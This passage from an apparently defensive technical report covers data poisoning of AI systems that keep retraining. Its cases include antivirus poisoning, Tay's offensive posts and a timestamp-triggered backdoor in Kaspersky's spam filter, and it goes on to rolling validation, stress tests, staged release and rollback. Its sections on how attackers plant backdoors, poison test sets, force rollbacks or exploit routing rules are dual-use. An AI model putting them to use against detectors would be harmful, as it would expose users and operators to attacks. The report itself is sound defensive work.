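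The makers of the main antivirus products discussed the attacks at a private meeting in Berlin in October 2013. Eugene Kaspersky says the participants considered whether the attacker was another antivirus company or a criminal group adjusting its malware to escape detection. They did not identify the attacker.

### One ransomware file in many copies

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists a 2020 incident called "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had uploaded many samples to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples contained equivalent text, had the same compile time and shared 74 to 98 percent of their code.

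The researchers found that the uploader had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to make all the copies from one file. According to MITRE, several companies classified the copies as part of the ransomware family, even though most would not run.

Those labels are the observed part of the case. MITRE also says that the copies poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to identify this ransomware. That is a reasonable inference about any company that trains on files from VirusTotal, but MITRE does not name such a company or model, report a change in any error rate, or cite a published source.

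The labels may have been correct, since a broken copy of a ransomware program still contains ransomware code, and blocking it harms nobody. But the copies could still harm the model by giving one original the weight of a thousand files in training, or by teaching it the quirks of metame's rewriting instead of the features that make the program dangerous. Nobody has published a measurement of either effect.

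The uploader's aim is also unknown. People rewrite malware to avoid detection, and an attacker who only wanted to see which products still recognised the rewritten copies would have left much the same evidence. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in another database of AI failures, repeats MITRE's description almost word for word, so it is not an independent source.

### What Tay repeated and what it learned

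In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter. Anyone with a Twitter account could talk to it, and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong* quotes the promise on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Tay soon posted racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours.

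Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised on 25 March. He said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016). eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that a spokesperson had earlier blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills".

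Part of the abuse required no learning. If a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay posted whatever came next, which a program can do without any change to its model. In a screenshot, a post copied this way looks just like one the chatbot generated itself.

eWeek reports that Tay also wrote offensive messages of its own. MITRE ATLAS attributes these to poisoned training. In its account, Tay trained on its conversations, users filled them with racist language, and Tay then repeated that language unprompted to innocent people. The statements by Lee and the spokesperson don't confirm this. Tay could have produced such messages without retraining, for example by reusing stored phrases from earlier conversations, drawing on its original training data or matching the tone of the message it was answering.

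Microsoft could distinguish between these explanations by sending the same messages to the version of Tay it released and the version it withdrew, with stored conversations removed from both. If only the withdrawn version replied offensively, it must have learned to do so from users. Microsoft has not published such a comparison. It is also not publicly known whether the company changed Tay's parameters during those hours or what share of the offensive messages were repetitions.

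Tay's posts were public and Microsoft accepted responsibility for them, so the harm is not in doubt. Microsoft has not confirmed that data poisoning caused the posts, although people often cite Tay as the standard example of it.

### Why operators may not notice or say

Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how Kaspersky Lab's researchers poisoned the company's own DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds back suspicious emails for a second check, and saw nothing unusual in their tests. They simulated an attacker who wanted the network to hold back all mail from one target company. To do this, they trained it on fake email headers that imitated the target's and were labelled "spam".

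The researchers measured precision, the share of flagged messages labelled as spam, and recall, the share of spam that the network flagged. Both stayed almost the same at every poisoning rate. They had put the fake headers into the test data as well as the training data, as would happen if an operator drew both from the same traffic, so the test counted a network's answers as correct when it applied the attacker's rule.

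This first attack needed a poisoning rate of more than 5 percent to work well. For a network trained on 100 million emails, that means 5 million planted messages, which Kaspersky Lab's monitoring would probably detect. The researchers then created a backdoor by timestamping the fake headers with the new version's release date. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the data, or 100,000 messages, was enough to make the network treat the company's mail as suspicious on that day. When they set the timestamp a year later instead, the tests showed no sign of the poisoning, and a trial run at release would have missed it too.

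Operators who notice harm may be unable to find its cause. Security executives told Reuters that antivirus products raise false alarms for many reasons and that companies catch many incidents after only a few customers have complained. In 2013 Microsoft knew what to look for, but when Batchelder and Jia searched three months of records for further attacks, they found six suspicious events and could not reach a conclusion about any of them.

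An operator that does find the cause has reasons not to publish it. A public account can drive away customers and reveal which part of the update cycle to attack. Securelist advises extreme care in disclosing how a company trains its models, and Bursztein keeps some of Gmail's methods secret. Microsoft nevertheless described its own failure at an industry conference seven months after it happened.

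It would be a mistake to treat silence as a sign of hidden attacks. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that someone has poisoned a service, and that its operator would keep quiet about 90 percent of such attacks. An operator with nothing to report also stays quiet. After hearing nothing, the chance of an attack is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.18 / 0.98 ≈ 18 percent.

Silence lowers the estimate slightly. If operators never disclosed attacks, it would stay at 20 percent, but no degree of secrecy could raise it.

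### How strong the evidence is

The grades below rate the evidence that data from outsiders changed a deployed system and caused harm. "Strong" means the operator traced the harm to planted data. "Partial" means a named source confirms an attack or some harm, but not that the attack caused harm through training. "Unproven" means the claim depends on unnamed witnesses or on inference.

| Case | Who supplied what | Did the system update on it? | Reported harm | Who says so | Grade |
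|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft antivirus, 2013 | Unknown uploader; harmless files with planted signature fragments | Yes, through new signatures; no retrained model named | False alarms for hundreds of thousands of customers | Microsoft staff: Jia and Batchelder | Strong for automatic updates, unproven for a learned model |
| Kaspersky Lab antivirus, 2012 | Unknown uploader; altered copies of popular programs | Yes, through its malware database; no retrained model named | False alarms, number unknown | The company's chief executive: Kaspersky | Strong for automatic updates, but without figures |
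| Gmail, 2017–18 | Spam groups; false "not spam" reports | Not stated | None stated | A Google employee: Bursztein | Partial: attempts only |
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users; offensive messages | Claimed by MITRE ATLAS, not confirmed by Microsoft | Offensive posts and withdrawal of the service | Microsoft, for the abuse and the posts | Partial: harm without proof of learning |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Unknown uploader; rewritten copies of one ransomware file | Inferred | None measured | MITRE ATLAS, crediting McAfee | Partial for the labels, unproven for damage to models |
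| Alleged sabotage by Kaspersky Lab | Allegedly its own staff; altered harmless files | Rivals' products allegedly did | Not tied to a specific attack | Two unnamed former employees, through Reuters; the company denies it | Unproven |

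## Testing an update cycle before deployment

Kaspersky Lab's own tests missed the poison in its spam filter because the training data and the test data came from the same traffic. This practice also hides ordinary failures. An operator who shuffles a year's prompts, trains on most of them and tests on the rest will usually see a good score, but a deployed model has to handle prompts that arrive after all of its training data.

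### Training on the past, testing on the future

Rolling validation keeps events in chronological order. For example, the operator trains a version on data up to the end of January and tests it on February's traffic. The operator then adds February's data to the training set, trains the next version and tests it on March's traffic. This continues to the end of the archive and gives a separate score for each month tested.

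Splitting attack data randomly into training and test sets inflates scores because many attacks are variations of one another. Suppose a jailbreak first appears in June and attackers post 200 variations of it by December. A random split that uses 80 percent of the data for training would put about 160 of them in the training set. The classifier then does well on the other 40, including some from June, when a real operator would have had no examples to train on.

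Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured this effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious. On random splits, two published malware detectors had F1 scores of 91 and 83 out of 100. When the researchers trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 58 and 32. A third detector, which used deep learning, scored about the same as the better of these on random splits but had the highest score of the three over time, averaging 64. Testing on random splits can therefore lead an operator to choose the wrong detector and overestimate how well it will perform.

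Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a fair test:

- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- Harmful and harmless examples must come from the same dates. If all the malware is older, a detector can score well just by recognising old apps.
- The test set must contain about the same share of malware as users encounter.

The third rule matters more than it may seem. One detector, trained mostly on malware, scored 30 when a tenth of the test apps were malicious and 96 when nine-tenths were. The second test had few harmless apps, so the detector could raise few false alarms.

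A simulated update cycle also has to account for when labels become available. Antivirus verdicts on a new app can take about a year to stabilise, so Pendlebury and colleagues used only apps old enough to have reliable verdicts. That is right for scoring a detector, but a simulation that retrains every month on final verdicts uses information its operator would not yet have had. The retraining simulations in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) avoid this. If labels arrive after a delay of τ, any calculation that needs labels can use only examples at least τ old, while checks on the inputs alone can use everything up to the present.

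The labelling budget also has to be realistic. Retraining every month on all new apps raised the scores of the two older detectors from 58 to 82 and from 32 to 68, but it required 71,988 labels over two years, or about 3,000 a month. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand, so labelling each month's apps would take more than 37 days. Labelling only the 10% of apps with the least certain classifications would take less than four days a month, and it gave scores of 80 and 66.

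Newer work on malware also finds that operators can manage with fewer labels and training runs. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, had experts label the most informative files and let the detector label those it was confident about. They report up to 90 percent less manual labelling, with detection comparable to full retraining. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, retrained only when new files looked statistically different from earlier ones. This was nearly as accurate as retraining at fixed intervals and needed far fewer updates. But outsiders can influence when such a model retrains by changing the traffic that triggers it.

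### Rolling tests of jailbreak detectors

In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues applied rolling validation to 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later.

Weekly retraining largely prevented this decline, even without human labels. Each week's detector labelled the prompts that arrived, and the next version trained on those labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, this method caught 99.7 percent of jailbreaks, the same as retraining on human labels, while the detector that was never retrained caught 95.8 percent.

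Piet and colleagues then looked for settings in which the method fails. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks caught at a 0.3 percent false positive rate when the first detector had one week of human-labelled data instead of a month.

| Retraining | On human labels | On the detector's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Every two months | 99.6 | 95.5 |
| Every month | 99.8 | 95.6 |
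| Every week | 99.8 | 97.3 |

The update interval hardly mattered when humans labelled the data. When the detector was retrained on its own labels, monthly updates improved it very little, probably because a weak first version mislabelled the data used to train later versions. A detector that started with a month of labelled data did equally well on the final month with weekly and monthly updates. An operator who tested each setting separately could easily miss that the effect of the interval depends on the source of the labels and the amount of initial data.

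These results probably overstate how well self-labelling works. The researchers generated 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts from 76 exploits, sampled by their popularity on a website, so most weeks would have contained many familiar attacks. They also assumed that attackers knew nothing about the detector. When tested on two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the data, the retrained detector caught only 10 and 14 percent of the prompts that drew out harmful answers.

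A new attack may also come from a source that the training data don't cover. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. On random splits, the classifier scored a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6 percent of the time (an AUC of 0.996). When Fomin left one whole dataset at a time out of training and tested on it, this fell to 91.2 percent. Many datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can learn, for example, that text formatted like a business email is harmless without learning anything about attacks.

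A rolling test can hold out a source as well as a period, for example by excluding one bug-bounty programme or forum from training altogether. The operator should also fix the blocking threshold before the test period begins, because choosing it afterwards would use information that would not be available at deployment. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that sets one threshold at a low false positive rate and checks whether it still works on datasets left out of training.

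### Replaying the whole cycle

Rolling validation replays attacks that people aimed at earlier models. It cannot show how those people would have reacted to the versions under test. A stress test of the whole cycle adds simulated attackers and runs many rounds of updates under different settings:

1. Collect past traffic, and record when each example arrived and when its label became available.
2. Choose values for the time between updates, the age of the oldest training data, the poisoning rate and the labelling delay.
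3. Train the first version on the examples and labels available at the start date.
4. Replay the next period's traffic. Let a simulated attacker query the current version and change its attacks in response. Submit simulated poison through the channels that outsiders really use, including the labelling and synthetic expansion steps.
5. Score the version on this traffic before training on any of it. Also record its decisions on a fixed probe set, a collection of prompts that stays the same throughout and never enters training.
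6. Train the next version on whatever the real pipeline would have selected and labelled by then. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for ten or twenty rounds.
7. Repeat each run with different random seeds and with attackers of different kinds and strengths.
8. Mark every combination of settings on a map as settled, unsettled or unclear. Run more tests between settled and unsettled combinations to locate the stability boundary, the settings beyond which successive updates stop settling.

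Testing three values for each of the four settings gives 81 combinations. With five random seeds, three attackers and 20 rounds, that comes to 24,300 training runs, or about 12,000 hours of computing if each run takes half an hour. Most operators would have to begin with a few extreme combinations and test the ones in between only where the results differ.

The earlier prompt-length example, in which attackers move the true average to 1 + εθ when the classifier's estimate is θ, is simple enough to map by calculation. Suppose they react strongly in the opposite direction, with ε = −2.5. Each update closes a share η of the gap between the current estimate and the newly labelled data:

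θ(next) = θ(now) + η(1 − 2.5θ(old) − θ(now)).

Here θ(old) is the version in use when those data arrived, which is the current version if labels are immediate and the previous version if they take one round.

| Share of the gap closed | Immediate labels | One round late | Two rounds late |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Half | Settled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| A quarter | Settled | Settled | Barely settled |

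Late labels make the cycle less stable because the operator keeps correcting for attackers' reactions to a version that is no longer in use. In the bottom right cell, the swings shrink by only about 3 percent a round and take about 23 rounds to halve. An operator should stay well away from such settings, since real attackers may react more strongly than simulated ones.

### Deciding whether a run has settled

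For a real classifier, the operator has to judge each run from the probe set. Suppose the probe set has 10,000 prompts, and the share of decisions that change from one version to the next is 4.0 percent, then 3.0, then 2.2. Each change is about 0.74 times the one before. If that continues, all later changes together will come to no more than

2.2 × 0.74 / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 6.3 percent,

so the cycle seems to be settling. In another run, the figures are 4.0, 4.9 and 6.1 percent. The changes grow by nearly a quarter each time, and after five more rounds they would exceed 17 percent. This suggests instability.

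The ratio between successive changes resembles the factor in the convergence theorem, but it is calculated from decisions on chosen prompts rather than distances between parameters. It is evidence about one simulation and may not hold in other settings.

Noise can mislead the operator in two ways. With only 500 probe prompts, change rates of 4.0 and 3.0 percent are 20 and 15 changed decisions, a difference that could easily be chance. Training is also partly random, which the operator can measure by training two versions on identical data with different seeds. If those two disagree on 2 percent of the probe set, the change rate between successive versions will level off near 2 percent even in a settled cycle, so a rate that has fallen from 3.0 to 2.2 percent has little further to fall.

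A change in the simulated attacker can be just as misleading. If the attacker finds a new technique in the third round, decisions may temporarily change more, even in a cycle that would soon settle. If it runs out of new techniques, the changes shrink for a reason that won't apply to real attackers. It helps to keep the attacker's abilities fixed within each run, then introduce new techniques in separate runs and measure how the cycle recovers.

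Some faults don't appear in these figures. A classifier that alternates between learning to detect role-play attacks and learning to detect cipher attacks might change 4 percent of its decisions every round, so the figures would stay constant. Comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier would expose the cycle, because those two would be almost the same. A classifier that blocks every prompt is perfectly stable, so the test also needs to check that error rates are acceptable.

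### Attackers who vary their methods

In *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Rivas and Piplai (2026) ran a stress test with several attackers. They used reinforcement learning to train each attacker to disguise malicious network traffic as harmless, and rewarded it for using different disguises from the others. The attackers took turns, and after each attack an automated defender chose a retraining method and updated the detector. The table gives the detector's average accuracy in percent.

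| Attacker | Before the attack | Under attack | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99.0 | 89.0 | 98.5 |
| Second | 96.2 | 34.8 | 92.2 |
| Third | 99.5 | 7.4 | 88.0 |
| Fourth | 94.5 | 4.3 | 92.4 |

Retraining restored most of the detector's accuracy every time, but the middle column shows that each retrained version was almost useless against the next attack. An operator who tested only after each update would miss this, so a stress test has to score each version on new attacks before retraining, as in step 5 above.

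The variety of attackers may not have caused the damage. In another test, the same attacker took all three turns, and accuracy fell to 89, 32 and 5 percent, much as it did with three different attackers. The detector may have become easier to fool with each retraining, or the attacker may have learned a new disguise each time. The experiment also used a single dataset and let the attackers alter the numbers that describe each packet. On a real network, an attacker would have to produce traffic that matches those numbers and still carries out the attack, which is harder.

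Lysenko, Isaiev and colleagues, in *An adaptive stabilization framework for resilient information systems*, tested a system that keeps an update only if it raises a stability index, which runs from 0 to 1. Under simulated manipulation, the index was 0.864 with this rule and 0.538 without it, and the system recovered in 1.1 seconds instead of 4.1. During drift, accuracy was 96.1 percent with the rule and 87.5 percent without it, and the false positive rate was 3.1 percent instead of 9.3.

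This is weak evidence that the system would withstand a real attacker. Lysenko and colleagues designed the artificial data stream and its disturbances themselves, and they give no formula for the index. In the abstract, they claim up to 34 percent higher accuracy and tests on a dataset called NSL-KDD, but they report neither in the results section. The acceptance rule also compares each candidate only with the version before it, so if an attacker poisons the data gradually, every candidate might pass. A useful next test would simulate an attacker who knows the rule.

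### Harm to small groups

A cycle can settle on a version with a good average score that fails one group of users completely. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 harmless queries, ten of them about storing farm fertiliser. The old version flags 100 queries, none of them about fertiliser. The new version flags the same 100 and all ten fertiliser queries, so the overall false positive rate rises from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. The standard error, the typical size of chance variation in such a rate, is

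√(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000) ≈ 0.001,

or 0.1 percentage points. A rise of one standard error would not normally stop a release, yet farmers can no longer get an answer to any of these questions.

If a group makes up a share *s* of the test set and its error rate rises by Δ, the overall rate rises by *s*Δ. Since Δ can't exceed 1, a group with fewer than 20 of the 10,000 queries can't move the overall rate by two standard errors. Collecting more queries in the same proportions would make the test more sensitive, but measuring each group separately would take far fewer queries.

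Ten queries are enough to reveal a total failure. If each query independently had a 1 percent chance of a false flag, the chance of all ten being flagged would be one in 10²⁰. Ten are too few to reliably reveal a partial failure, though. If the false positive rate on fertiliser queries rose to 20 percent, there would be an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) that all ten passed. A hundred queries would almost certainly show the problem, so an operator may have to write extra harmless prompts for each group.

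Testing many groups produces false warnings. With 200 groups and a 5 percent chance of a false warning in each, about ten will appear after every update, even if nothing is wrong. The operator can retest those groups on fresh prompts and stop the release only if the problem persists.

Choosing the groups is the harder task. An attacker who plants targeted false positives, as Huang and colleagues did with file formats and product names, will look for a group the operator has not listed. To find unlisted groups, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same harmless queries, collect those only the new version flags, and sort them by topic, format, language and customer. This can reveal a cluster on one topic even if the overall false-positive rate hardly changes.

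### From test to release

The operator should set release thresholds before seeing the test scores. These might include a maximum false negative rate on known attacks, a maximum false positive rate overall and in each group, and a maximum drop in performance from the best earlier version. Thresholds apply only to what the tests measure. For example, the sycophantic GPT-4o update passed its evaluations because none of them tested for sycophancy.

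The next step is a shadow run, in which the new version processes live traffic but its decisions have no effect. This tests it on current prompts without risk to users. Staff can concentrate on the prompts where the two versions disagree. In the hypothetical chatbot from the beginning, the old version blocked 268 prompts a day and the new one 488. If the new version blocked everything the old one did, staff would have 220 disagreements a day to read.

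To learn how attackers will react to the new version, the operator needs a canary release, which gives that version a small share of real traffic. In a shadow run, attackers still face the old version. Small groups are a problem here too. If the canary handles 5 percent of 10,000 daily prompts and 0.1 percent of all prompts are about fertiliser, the new version will receive an average of one fertiliser question every two days.

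Canaries delay good updates as well as bad ones. Sadeghian and colleagues compared ways of managing updates on 13 streams of data. They scored each by its number of correct predictions, minus penalties for retraining, alerts and reversals. When one retraining carried the same penalty as one wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. Removing it also removed the ability to reverse an update, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the delay. The experiment also gave every error the same penalty. A canary is more useful to an operator for whom one bad release could do serious harm.

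All of these checks depend on clean test data. Rolling validation alone would not expose poisoned samples like those in Kaspersky Lab's spam filter, because an attacker can keep submitting them every month.

A poisoned test set can also block a good update. Suppose an attacker gets 100 real jailbreaks into a test set of 10,000 supposedly harmless prompts. A new version that catches all of them will seem to have a false positive rate one percentage point higher than a version that misses them. An operator with a strict limit on false positives might then keep the weaker version.

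The probe set and the most important group tests should therefore come from a trusted set, labeled by people who did not label the training data. The operator should keep these tests secret and regularly replace some of the prompts, because successive versions are likely to fit prompts that are used repeatedly. Recent traffic is still needed to find new failures, but a good score on it should not override a bad score on trusted data.

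### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop, test and release them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

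Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. If such a system keeps learning after release, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops. The article also calls for measures against data poisoning and adversarial inputs where appropriate. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

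Most spam filters and jailbreak classifiers would fall outside both sets of rules. Even for the systems it covers, Article 15 doesn't specify a test for feedback loops, so providers have to decide how many rounds to simulate and what counts as stable.

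## Rolling back a harmful update

Tests miss some faults, so an operator must be able to roll back a harmful update that is already in use by returning the service to an earlier version. Reloading the old parameters is not enough, because a classifier's behaviour also depends on its settings, and the data that caused the fault may still be stored for the next round of training.

### What to save with each version

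Suppose the old classifier in the chatbot example blocked every prompt that scored 0.6 or more. The new one tends to give higher scores, so the company raised the threshold to 0.8. If the company restores the old parameters but leaves the threshold at 0.8, the old classifier lets through every attack that scores between 0.6 and 0.8. If 50 of the 170 attacks it used to catch fall in that range, it misses 80 attacks out of 200, and its false negative rate rises from 15 to 40 percent.

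The company therefore has to save the threshold and the chatbot's system instructions with the parameters. To rebuild a version without some of its data, it also needs the training data, a record of where each example came from, and the labelling rules used at the time. For example, if labellers began in March to count questions about drug doses as harmful, a February version retrained on current labels will differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the fault. The company can check the restored version against saved test results, since it should make the same decisions on the same prompts as before.

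The record for each training example should give the account that submitted it, the time it entered the store, who labelled it and which model versions trained on it. Synthetic examples also need a link to the submission they came from. Without that link, an operator who finds one of Huang and colleagues' poisoned jailbreaks might delete it but keep the three training examples that the expansion model made from it.

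The US National Security Agency recommends that operators keep detailed records of how they obtained, processed and changed their data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). It also recommends cryptographically signed ledgers that allow new entries but no changes to old ones. Without such a ledger, an intruder who could plant data might also change the recorded dates.

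Storage limits how far back an operator can roll back a model. An update every five hours produces 1,752 versions a year. If each version has 12 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, a year of versions takes up about 42 terabytes. Keeping every version from the past month and one per week before that takes much less space, but rolling back more than a month may then discard up to a week of harmless updates.

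### Staged release and the signal to go back

A staged release starts as a canary and increases the new version's share of traffic in steps, for example from 1 percent to 5, 25 and then 100 percent. The requirements in Google's *Canarying Releases* include ways to deploy a change to part of a service and to evaluate whether the change is good or bad.

ACM Queue (2018) describes a Google service that automates the evaluation. It compares the part of a system running the new version with a control group running the old one, and checks only whether the new version is "meaningfully worse". Comparing the two at the same time helps engineers avoid mistaking a change in traffic for an effect of the update. For example, if a wave of attacks begins overnight, both versions will block more prompts than they did the day before.

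The comparison can't reveal a fault that the new version and the control share. If poisoned data entered training two updates ago, both may refuse the same harmless questions. The operator can catch this by also comparing the new version with an older one on a trusted set.

A rollback trigger has to allow for chance. If the new version receives 5 percent of 10,000 daily prompts, about 490 of them will be harmless. With a true false positive rate of 1 percent, the standard error over one day is

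√(0.01 × 0.99 / 490) ≈ 0.0045,

or 0.45 percentage points. A trigger at two standard errors above 1 percent would be 1.9 percent, so a version that wrongly blocks 3 percent would usually exceed it on the first day. A rise to 1.5 percent would take more than three days of traffic to reach two standard errors. Staff also have to read the blocked prompts to find out which were harmless, though at this traffic there would be only about 24 a day.

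Missed attacks take longer to show up, so the operator can replay known attacks against the new version every day and treat any large drop in detection as a trigger for rollback. A single confirmed jailbreak in a dangerous field or a cluster of complaints from one customer or about one topic may also justify a rollback, even if the overall rates look normal.

Software can automatically reverse a staged release when a metric crosses a set limit. Other signals need a person with the authority to act on them. Testers expressed doubts about the GPT-4o update before its release, but OpenAI gave more weight to favourable ratings. An operator can reduce the risk of discounting such warnings by letting an on-call engineer stop a release without the agreement of the team that built it.

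Attackers may also try to cause a rollback, since the old version could be vulnerable to an attack that the new one blocks. Ten extra false alarms a day would raise the measured false positive rate in this example by about two percentage points. An attacker who has found harmless prompts that the new version blocks could submit them from a few accounts, so the operator should limit how much each account can affect the measured rate. A second person should approve any rollback that would make a serious attack possible again.

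### Restoring, retraining and editing

An operator can undo an update by restoring an old checkpoint, by removing the suspect data and retraining, or by editing the current model to remove the data's influence. The last method is called machine unlearning.

Restoring a checkpoint is usually the fastest way to undo a harmful update. It brings back the old behaviour but also the old weaknesses, and it doesn't change the data store. arc42's *Canary deployment*, a guide for software architects, points out that traffic can return to the old version immediately, but correct behaviour also depends on what the new version wrote to shared storage.

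In adaptive retraining, restoring an earlier model doesn't remove harmful data from the next training set. Suppose a classifier trained on poisoned jailbreak reports blocks every question about a competitor's product. The company restores the previous version on Monday, and the questions get through again. On Tuesday, the scheduled update trains on the stored data, which still includes examples made from those reports, and the fault returns. The company has to pause updates or exclude the suspect data before it restores the earlier version. If the faulty classifier also labelled new prompts, the company has to check those labels too.

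A company can undo the effect of poisoned data by removing it and retraining, provided it finds enough of the poisoned examples and starts from parameters that were never trained on them. If each update continues from the last version's parameters, deleting the examples leaves their past effect in place. The company then has to return to a version from before the poisoned examples were used and train it on the remaining data.

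Unlearning is meant to get the same result without repeating the training, so it is more attractive when retraining takes a lot of time and compute. Anthropic can build a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes, so a method that used a tenth of the compute would save little more than half an hour. The saving could be much greater for a large chatbot.

### Finding the last clean version

Frequent releases make a harmful update harder to roll back. Suppose a service releases a new version every five hours, like Jackson and colleagues' coding agent at its fastest. If version 100 begins to refuse a harmless topic as soon as it goes live, and staff notice 72 hours later, the service is already running version 114.

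Version 99 looks like the obvious restore point because it showed no fault. But the data records show that the first suspect submission entered the store at 22:00 on Sunday. If the service closes each training set two hours before release, the order of events is as follows:

| Version | Training data closed | Released | Suspect data in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | Sunday 21:00 | Sunday 23:00 | No |
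| 99 | Monday 02:00 | Monday 04:00 | Yes, but no visible fault |
| 100 | Monday 07:00 | Monday 09:00 | Yes, first visible fault |
| 114 | Thursday 05:00 | Thursday 07:00 | Yes |

Restoring version 98, the last clean version, discards the 16 versions after it, including every legitimate improvement since Sunday night. An operator who trains on labelled examples can recover much of that improvement by retraining version 98 on the clean data from those days. This is harder with live reinforcement learning, because the later data record users' reactions to versions 99 to 114, and the method requires reactions to the version being trained.

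When the entry date is unknown, the operator can test stored versions on the inputs that revealed the fault. Three weeks of updates produce about 100 versions. The operator tests the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Seven tests are enough to find the first faulty version, as long as every later version also has the fault.

That version shows only the latest date the poisoning could have begun. Version 99 would have passed this test, but an attacker who poisons a model gradually may have started weeks earlier. The operator can look for the earliest submission that resembles the suspect ones or comes from the same accounts, and restore a version from before that submission. If the records are too poor for that, the safest restore point is the original base model. The operator can retrain it on a trusted set, then add the stored data back in blocks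 by date and test after each block. These tests will still miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows.

Federated learning poses a similar problem. Many phones or organisations train copies of a model on their own data, and a central server combines the changes they send. If some participants turn out to be malicious, the server can't just subtract their past changes, because honest participants calculated their later changes from a model that was already poisoned.

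Retraining a shared model without the attackers removes their influence, but the other participants must repeat their work. In *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022), the server saves the shared model and every participant's changes in each round. After detecting the attackers, it uses this history to rebuild the model with little computing or communication by the participants. The method recovered accurate models on four datasets, after both backdoor attacks and attacks on general accuracy.

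The server may not need the full training history to recover. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a method that uses only selected records and starts from an earlier model that the attackers had not significantly affected. That model may still be slightly poisoned, but starting from it loses less honest training than going back further. In tests on three datasets, the method was faster and used less memory than previous ones.

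*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) describes a method that also rebuilds a model from stored snapshots, and corrects its estimates using exact changes requested from participants at regular intervals. The method doesn't work if the attackers were active in the first window of training, because there is no earlier snapshot.

### When the old version is also unsafe

Even a clean restore point may be worse than the faulty version in one respect. In a hypothetical case, a new classifier blocks 95 percent of attempts at a certain role-play attack, while the old one blocks 10 percent. The new classifier also refuses every question about storing fertiliser. Each day, the service receives 40 such attempts, four of which mention fertiliser, and 60 harmless questions about fertiliser.

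| Response | Time needed | Fertiliser questions refused per day | Attacks passed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the new version | None | 60 | 2 |
| Restore the old version | One hour | 1 | 36 |
| Restore the old version and block known attack wording | One hour | 1 | 18 |
| Keep the new version, but send prompts about fertiliser to the old one | One hour | 1 | 5 at first, up to 36 later |
| Correct the data and retrain | Two days | 2 | 3 |

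After a full rollback, the model answers 59 more harmless questions but lets through 34 more attacks. This reduces the total harm only if refusing one harmless question does more than 34/59, or about 58 percent, as much harm as one successful attack. That may be true of a spam filter, since losing a customer's order can be worse than receiving a junk email, but it is unlikely to be true of a classifier that blocks requests for help with weapons.

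The fourth response looks best for the first two days, but once attackers notice the rule, they can reach the old classifier by mentioning fertiliser in every prompt. Staff would have to watch the traffic that the rule diverts and withdraw the rule if attacks increase. Blocking known wording stops working when attackers rephrase the prompt.

Retraining is the better permanent repair here. The company could, for example, delete the reports that caused the refusals and add harmless questions about fertiliser to the training data. This is only a partial fix, because the same reports may have caused other faults that nobody has found. The company could apply the temporary rule at once and remove it when the retrained model passes its tests. OpenAI followed a similar order with GPT-4o, changing the system prompt before restoring the earlier model.

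### Tracing a fault to its source

Developers need to know which training examples caused a fault before they can delete the right ones. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start from a single input that the model got wrong. Their method groups the training examples by their effect on the parameters, removes one group's influence from a copy of the model, and checks whether the copy still makes the mistake. If it does, the method rules that group out and divides the rest again, until only the responsible examples remain.

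In one test, the poisoned model's loss for the attacker's chosen answer was 0.09. A low loss means that the model favours that answer. Removing a clean group changed the loss to 0.02, while removing a poisoned group raised it to 6.91. The method uses this difference to separate the groups.

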